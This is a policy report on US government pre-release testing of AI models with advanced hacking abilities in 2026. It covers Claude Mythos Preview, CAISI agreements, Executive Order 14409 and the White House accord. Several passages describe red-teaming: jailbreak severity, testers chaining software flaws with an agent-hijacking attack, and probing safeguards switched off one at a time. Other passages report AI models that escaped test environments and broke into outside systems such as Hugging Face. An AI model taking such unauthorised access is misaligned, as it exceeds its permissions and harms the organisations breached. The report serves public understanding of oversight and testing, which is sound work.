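# Voluntary and directed US government access to AI models with advanced cyber capabilities before release

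## Cyber-capable AI models and the ways a government can get access before release

Pre-release access is a government's use or testing of an AI model before the developer offers it to the public. In the United States it began in 2024 with voluntary agreements between a small testing body in the Commerce Department and two AI companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). It expanded and became more contested in 2026. The newest frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far) had become so good at breaking into computers that officials wanted to see them early and, in some cases, to have a say in who else could use them. In June 2026 the government issued an executive order with a voluntary review window, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models, and asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

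### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An AI model has advanced cyber capabilities if it can find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks at least as well as skilled experts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as two separate skills. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt a computer's memory. Exploit development means working out the exact input that uses the weakness to crash the program or run the attacker's commands. Attackers need both skills, while defenders need vulnerability discovery to know what to repair and can use a working exploit to prove that a suspected flaw is real.

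*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found during Anthropic's own testing in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could send a start value about two billion places from the real one, far enough to overflow the arithmetic that compares positions. OpenBSD would then treat one number as both too low and too high, delete the only entry in a list, and try to attach a new entry to the deleted one. This crashed the machine, and anyone able to connect to it could trigger the crash. The model found the flaw after a prompt that amounted to a request for a security vulnerability, in a search of a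 thousand runs that cost under $20,000. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed the flaw, but an attacker who found it first could have used it to knock servers offline.

Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the same gains made the model better at patching. If they are right, a developer cannot easily keep the defensive skills and remove the offensive ones. The developer can still control who uses the model and which requests it answers.

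Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues used it to rerun an older experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and they had a complete exploit by morning.

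Those figures come from the model's developer, but outside testers also saw a jump. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

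Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, and Epoch was less sure about the model's ability to discover vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model. The strongest reason for treating Mythos Preview as something new is therefore its skill at developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names that skill as a primary motive for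 withholding general release.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, the tools that feed random input to a program until something breaks. But they worry about the transition. At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Because repair was much slower than discovery, it is very valuable for defenders to have the model a few months before attackers do.

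### Mythos Preview reaches the White House

Anthropic tried to create such a head start itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Mythos Preview for defensive work, as would more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. These are trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before general release, usually to defend important systems. Anthropic had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to ordinary customers. It had been discussing the model with US officials, but the decision to restrict access was its own.

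Federal agencies then asked a private company, Anthropic, for access. On 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to join the list of users, and that one concern was that hackers with such tools could breach the financial system. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) also reports that the administration sought wider access.

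Anthropic and the government were already in a bitter dispute. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts. Sources told Axios that both sides wanted to keep the dispute out of the talks about Mythos.

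David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thought the alarm was out of proportion. He complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", but acknowledged that there was "some truth to it", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

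### From internal use to general release

A frontier model can pass through four stages of access. The developer's own staff use it first, then government testers may get access, then trusted partners, and ordinary customers can use it at general release. The order can change, and a model may never reach general release. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April, while the Treasury was still asking for access ten days after that date. The June executive order provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government testing before a developer shares a model with trusted partners.

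The same underlying model can also be at two stages of release at once. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has much stronger protections against misuse.

The most important of those protections are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests to a model or dangerous answers from it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks ambiguous requests, such as one to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably innocent, as a "safety margin". Widening this margin stops more attackers but also blocks more programmers with legitimate requests.

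A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks answers within the safety margin, which are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. It also points out that the industry has no agreed scale for their severity, which leaves governments with no agreed threshold for stepping in. The government's directive of 12 June came after a report that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak of Fable 5.

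### The agencies

Six federal bodies recur in the events of 2026:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, runs export controls.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, and its director determines which models exceed the executive order's classified cyber threshold.
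- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, deals with threats to the country's physical and digital infrastructure.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also in the White House, advises the President on science and technology.

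The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with others. The Brennan Center doubts they are equipped for it, because CISA has lost a third of its staff under this administration and the Treasury has expertise in bank security but not in AI risk generally. Commerce has only a consulting role in the classified testing, yet its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the most forceful step of the summer, ten days after Trump signed the order.

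CAISI has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, so CAISI now appears as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its place in the government may also be changing. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

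### Five instruments

Officials have several ways to influence a release. They differ in whether the company may refuse and in what follows if it does.

| Instrument | May the company refuse? | What follows if it does? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement: a testing arrangement that a developer may decline or leave | Yes | No legal penalty | CAISI's testing agreements |
| Executive request: an appeal from officials to delay or limit a release, with no legal order behind it | Yes | No legal penalty, though officials have other ways to show displeasure | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
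| Directive: a government order that the company must obey by law | No | Legal penalties | The export-control letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 |
| Negotiated exception: permission for named users or uses while a restriction stands | Yes | The restriction continues in full | Mythos 5 for selected US organisations, 26 June 2026 |
| Binding rule: an enforceable duty in statute or regulation for every developer within its scope | No | Enforcement on the same terms for all | Anthropic called for such rules on 30 June 2026 |

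The executive order's testing framework belongs in the first row. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported its completion in early August. The public has had little chance to judge how voluntary the framework is. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it was still unpublished in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that ONCD later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that developers need the government's approval to release a model although no law requires it.

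The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Its terms include independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

These instruments can give the government access to a model, restrict other people's use of it, or both. A CAISI agreement gives testers access and leaves the developer free to sell to anyone. The June directive barred foreign nationals from using two models but gave officials no new right to examine either. The executive order is harder to classify, because a developer that waits out 30 days of testing also keeps its model from everyone else during that time. Access for one government may also come with less access for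 another. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

### Timeline, August 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI |
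| February 2026 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing partners |
| 17 April 2026 | Wiles and Bessent meet Amodei at the White House |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces further testing agreements |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump calls off the signing of an AI executive order |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a revised version, Executive Order 14409 |
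| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June 2026 | BIS bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers at the administration's request, AsiaOne reports; the government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June 2026 | The government lifts the export controls on both models |
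| 1 July 2026 | Fable 5 returns to general release |
| Early August 2026 | The White House completes the voluntary testing framework |
| 25 September 2026 | Kelly covers reports that British testers will not get new OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 6 October 2026 | Anthropic opens a three-tier access programme for security professionals, with Glasswing members in the "Specialized Access" tier |
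| Late October 2026 | ONCD refuses to release key documents on the testing framework |
| 8 November 2026 | PBS News carries the report on CAISI officials and the White House |
| 18 November 2026 | Terrill reports on the government's switch to the term "super intelligence" |

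## Voluntary testing agreements between AI companies and the US government

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had grown out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

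Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a document that records how two parties intend to work together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement and wrote that it was important for pre-release testing to happen at the national level, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

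### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI. The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after both changes. Early in Trump's term, the institute was expected to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But it kept testing models, published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

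On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not list the new terms, but its emphasis had clearly moved since 2024, from safety risks and how to mitigate them to national security and "the state of international AI competition". It also no longer mentioned the British institute.

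The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering some form of pre-clearance for new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), people at top AI companies said they were working with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". They also wanted the government's help in getting defensive tools to network defenders.

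CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins when the company gives the testers access to a model, which can happen well before the model is finished. Anthropic explains in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the two institutes began as consultations and grew into continuing access at various stages of development.

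The version of a model that a company provides depends on what the testers want to measure. Ordinary safeguards make it harder to measure how dangerous a model could be, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Tests of these versions show roughly what an attacker could do with the model after getting past its protections.

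Testing safeguards requires a different kind of access, with the protections switched on. Testers also work faster if they know how the protections operate. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually full list of what the company shared with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers got prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off individual defences so that the testers could probe the system one part at a time, and disabled the mechanism that would normally have banned their accounts. OpenAI has not given a comparable list for CAISI.

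The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. This matters for cyber work because a realistic test may draw on methods or targets that the government keeps secret. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they regularly provide feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, convened by CAISI and focused on AI and national security. NIST's announcement does not name the agencies.

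The company then receives the findings and decides how to respond. NIST describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can keep testing after release, when it can examine the finished product with real users' settings and connections. It can also examine safeguards alone, as it later did with Fable 5.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements. The figure is hard to interpret further because NIST does not distinguish tests before release from tests after it, or long investigations from short ones.

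### What the testing has changed

The best-documented flaws that CAISI found were in ChatGPT Agent, a product OpenAI had already released to the public in July 2025. The agent can operate a computer on a user's behalf and log in to websites. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system's parts worked together, but the team attacked the released version. It found two security vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites.

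The CAISI team at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other defences blocked them. The team later bypassed those defences by combining the conventional software flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

The British work offers better evidence of repairs before release. UK AISI started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and three months before GPT-5. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks in prototype systems, OpenAI strengthened the prototypes, and the testers tried again. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. OpenAI says the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led it to change the product's engineering, how it enforced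 its policies and how it trained its classifiers. The company does not date each repair, and the work continued through both launches, but the repeated testing and repair began while the safeguards were still prototypes.

By the end, UK AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger. A universal attack still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many of OpenAI's misuse alarms, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

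Anthropic has had a similar experience with both governments. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, testers worked with early safeguards and data from Anthropic's classifiers, and the company used their findings to change its defences. UK AISI has also described how it and CAISI work with companies to find and fix vulnerabilities.

These accounts are good evidence that government testers can find things a developer's own staff miss. They are weaker evidence about how the agreements work in general, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose which collaborations to write about, and a company has little reason to publicise a finding it disputed or did not fix.

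### What the agreements leave out

Under these agreements, CAISI can tell a company about a serious problem its testers find before a launch, but it cannot stop the release. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a minimum testing period or a level of danger at which a developer must delay release.

The announcements also don't mention any duty to publish test results. The public learns about a test if CAISI or the company discloses it. OpenAI, for example, described a CAISI biology evaluation in GPT-5.5's system card, which covers the model's tests and risks. NIST did not name the unreleased models in CAISI's 40 evaluations, so nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether a warning about one of them was ignored.

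A company can also leave its agreement without a legal penalty, and the government made few lasting promises. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, and a later secretary could reassign that role. A month after the May announcement, Trump's executive order set up a separate review for the most cyber-capable models. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI's lack of a role in that order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

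### Arguments for and against voluntary testing

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. CAISI could announce three new partners within a month of Mythos Preview because it did not have to wait for Congress or write a regulation. Its staff also drafted the agreements to be flexible, so that the tests can change as the models do. A fixed list of legally required tests would have become badly outdated between 2024 and 2026. But the same flexibility makes it hard to predict what testing will look like in two years. The Commerce Department changed the institute's name, director and priorities in about a year, then rewrote the terms of the older agreements to match.

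A better argument for the voluntary design is that it encourages candour. OpenAI gave UK AISI material that would be extremely useful to an attacker, and its engineers spent months building special configurations for the testers. OpenAI argues that continuing collaborations like this can go deeper than one-off pre-launch tests. A law could force a company to hand over a model but would have trouble making its engineers helpful. A company that expects a bad result to block its product also has a reason to show testers as little as possible.

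This is a drawback of compulsory testing, but it does not mean that all testing should be optional. The law could require a minimum, such as access to the model a certain number of days before release, and leave companies free to share more. Their willingness to do so would probably depend on what officials could do with the findings. Companies can more easily trust testers who can only advise than testers whose report might lead to a ban, and the law could require access without giving officials the power to ban a model.

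Critics doubt that companies will keep cooperating when it becomes expensive. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, asked Congress to make the review in Trump's June executive order mandatory. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, warned that large technology companies "will still try to cut corners on safety and security", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. His warning also applies to CAISI's voluntary agreements.

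OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all signed without any legal duty to do so, which counts in the voluntary system's favor. But signing does not settle how far ahead of release a company provides a model or how much time the testers get, and a company in a hurry would shorten both. The companies may also have signed partly because regulation was possible, given what their employees told Axios about avoiding harsher steps. If regulation became less likely, the voluntary system could weaken even if no company formally left it.

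Past access does not guarantee future access. Britain's UK AISI had been given access before, but Anthropic did not give it the Mythos 5.1 model before release. eWeek notes that a review after release can still uncover problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

Companies may also exaggerate what their models can do. One person Axios quoted in June thought that the leading developers had good reasons for raising alarms but also had "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", and that the government therefore needed to be able to evaluate the models itself. CAISI's agreements help officials judge companies' claims, but are less helpful to hospitals, banks and other customers unless CAISI or the company publishes the results.

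Another worry is that testers who depend on a company's goodwill will go easy on it. The ChatGPT Agent case suggests otherwise, since the CAISI team kept working on flaws that it could have dismissed as harmless. A finding that threatened to delay an important launch would be a harder test, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe one.

Voluntary testing also tends to follow the priorities of the administration in office. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the Trump administration as relying on developers' cooperation and focusing more on cybersecurity and national security than on broader AI safety. A mandatory scheme could be just as narrow, but Congress would have to put its scope in writing and could debate it publicly.

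### The White House accord of September 2026

By the autumn the administration was also asking companies to examine themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included four chief executives, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. The document, which Trump posted online, has one page of terms and one of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

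The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these incidents with a promise that models will not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

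The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits but set no dates. They added them on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date set in December |
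|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company repairs any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
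| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The January board meeting is only an aim. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a committee meet and review compliance. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before any outside audit is complete.

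The accord does not give the government access to models. In the text that Webindia123 reproduces, the companies do not promise to submit models to CAISI, notify officials before a release or wait for approval. Each company chooses its own external auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, which may give officials a better idea of what the companies are doing but does not give them a model to test.

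The accord's signatories also differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five companies in NIST's two announcements. An outside auditor may therefore examine controls at Meta that CAISI has no announced agreement to test.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had signed it, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026: *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for both readings, because the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law but commit to carrying them out either way. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times.

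## The June 2026 executive order and its thirty-day window

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, almost four months before the accord. It invites developers to give the government early access to their most cyber-capable models. Much of the order is about defending the government's own computer networks, but Section 3 is about frontier models.

Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May. That version would have required companies to submit models up to 90 days before launch, according to BOL News' *OpenAI to submit future ChatGPT models for US government review*. The administration softened it after the public and industry criticized it and Trump himself objected. The newsletter binarybreakaway notes in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* that the signed order no longer mentions "vetting" or "evaluating" models and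 instead has developers give the government "access". The change in wording matters less than it seems to, because Section 3(a) still requires officials to assess what models can do.

### The classified benchmark and the NSA director

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified set of tests to measure models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no numerical threshold and no public definition of the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this gap as a matter for Congress to consider.

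The director of the NSA has the final say, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA but does not need their agreement. Exactly what the director decides is less clear. The agencies are to "determine the threshold", and "such a determination" is then left to the director. That phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both.

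Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model exceeds the threshold without learning what the threshold is.

Designation determines which models the government would like to see early, but does not restrict them. It marks a model as dangerous in the wrong hands, but also as one that defenders may need. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

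The designation also depends on the developer's cooperation. Section 3 does not let the government force a company to hand over an unreleased model. A model far above the threshold could go undesignated because its developer never asked for designation, at least until the NSA could test the version on public sale.

### What a developer may do

Section 3(b) directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers and lists three things a developer could do under it.

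A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Companies need the answer early because a review could change their launch dates.

The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer one week and still meet the terms. Section 3 does not specify what the testers must do in that time, whether they owe the company a report, or what happens if they find something alarming on the last day.

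This access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The condition on use could be important because the government is a potential customer as well as a tester. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The order leaves the framework to determine whether staff who receive a model for testing may also use it operationally.

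Developers also have reasons to care about the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that gather sensitive details about models could become a target for attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

The third option is to choose trusted partners together with the government. Anthropic had picked its own partners for Project Glasswing, though it was talking to officials at the time. Under the order, officials can help decide which banks, utilities or software companies get early access. Section 3(b) lists the purposes as secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but gives no criteria for choosing among applicants.

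### The disclaimer

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. In July a White House official used this clause to argue that OpenAI had not needed approval to release GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies.

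The order's disclaimer states only that Section 3 creates no power to license models. It does not forbid officials from restricting a model under another law, so Axios' description of the order as barring mandatory licensing is too broad. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing authority, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the signing. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

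Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system because it does not invoke a statute that would allow one. If so, the disclaimer mostly repeats what was already true, but developers can still use it as a public statement to quote back to officials.

### When the thirty days run

The order's 30-day window comes before a model's release to other trusted partners, as the Council on Foreign Relations correctly reports. That release may be much earlier than the public one. Many accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, wrongly place the 30 days before public release.

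Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public six weeks later, on 12 April, and offers the government the full 30 days.

| Date | Under the order's text | Under the common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Government access begins | No outside access |
| 1 March | Partners get the model; the 30 days end | Partners get the model |
| 13 March | Partners continue their work | Government access begins |
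| 12 April | General release | General release; the 30 days end |

Under the order's text, officials first see the model 72 days before its public release. Under the misreading, they first see it 30 days before release, 12 days after the partners do.

If the government tests a model before the partners get access, it can learn what the model does while the developer still controls it. It can also help choose suitable partners, which would be hard for a model it had not seen. But the order can keep defenders waiting for up to a month, which matters if the partners are meant to repair software before attackers get similar tools. Testing at the same time as the partners would avoid the delay but give up the early warning.

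The order also doesn't specify how much time must pass between partner access and general release. The developer in the example could release the model to everyone on 2 March or limit it to partners for a year. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners on the same day, 9 June. A full thirty-day window before that launch would have started on 10 May, more than three weeks before the order was issued. The order also has no rule for counting the days if a developer skips the partner stage.

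The missing gap also complicates the comparison with the May draft. BOL News counts both the draft's 90 days and the signed order's 30 days from public launch, which is wrong for the signed order. If it is right for the draft, the draft would have given officials access to the example model on 12 January, only 18 days before the signed order does, on 30 January. The larger change is that the signed order makes this access voluntary, whereas the draft required it.

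### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on Monday 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. On 4 August, officials presented the final version to a small group of companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those privy to it.

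Even these companies may not have a copy. Sources told Axios that officials did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the document, so the companies are essentially relying on memory. Accounts of what the companies agreed to also differ. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that those present agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting.

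What the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, mostly speaking to Axios:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks.
- The framework excludes open models, and it states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
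- Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release and not early versions.

The leaked framework's definition seems narrower than the order's in one respect and possibly wider in another. The order's coverage depends on a cyber threshold, which an open model could exceed as easily as a closed one. "National security risks" could also include biological or chemical dangers that a cyber benchmark would not measure. Neither that term nor "state-of-the-art" is clearly defined, and one source summarized the government's message to industry as "you know what I mean".

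The rules on handling models are just as uncertain. Axios' sources said "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who might then be unable to use their newest model while officials examined it. That would be expensive for a company that relies on its models for research. But the order lists insider risk among the protections that apply when the government has access, so the limit may apply to government employees instead.

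The preference for nearly finished models makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but testers miss what happens earlier in development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan writes that OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May and an unreleased model. A review in the last month before release would not have prevented a breach that began during development. Sources also told Axios that the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

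The government is also publishing less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carry out the order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's evaluations. If they do, work that CAISI used to report on publicly might become part of a classified process.

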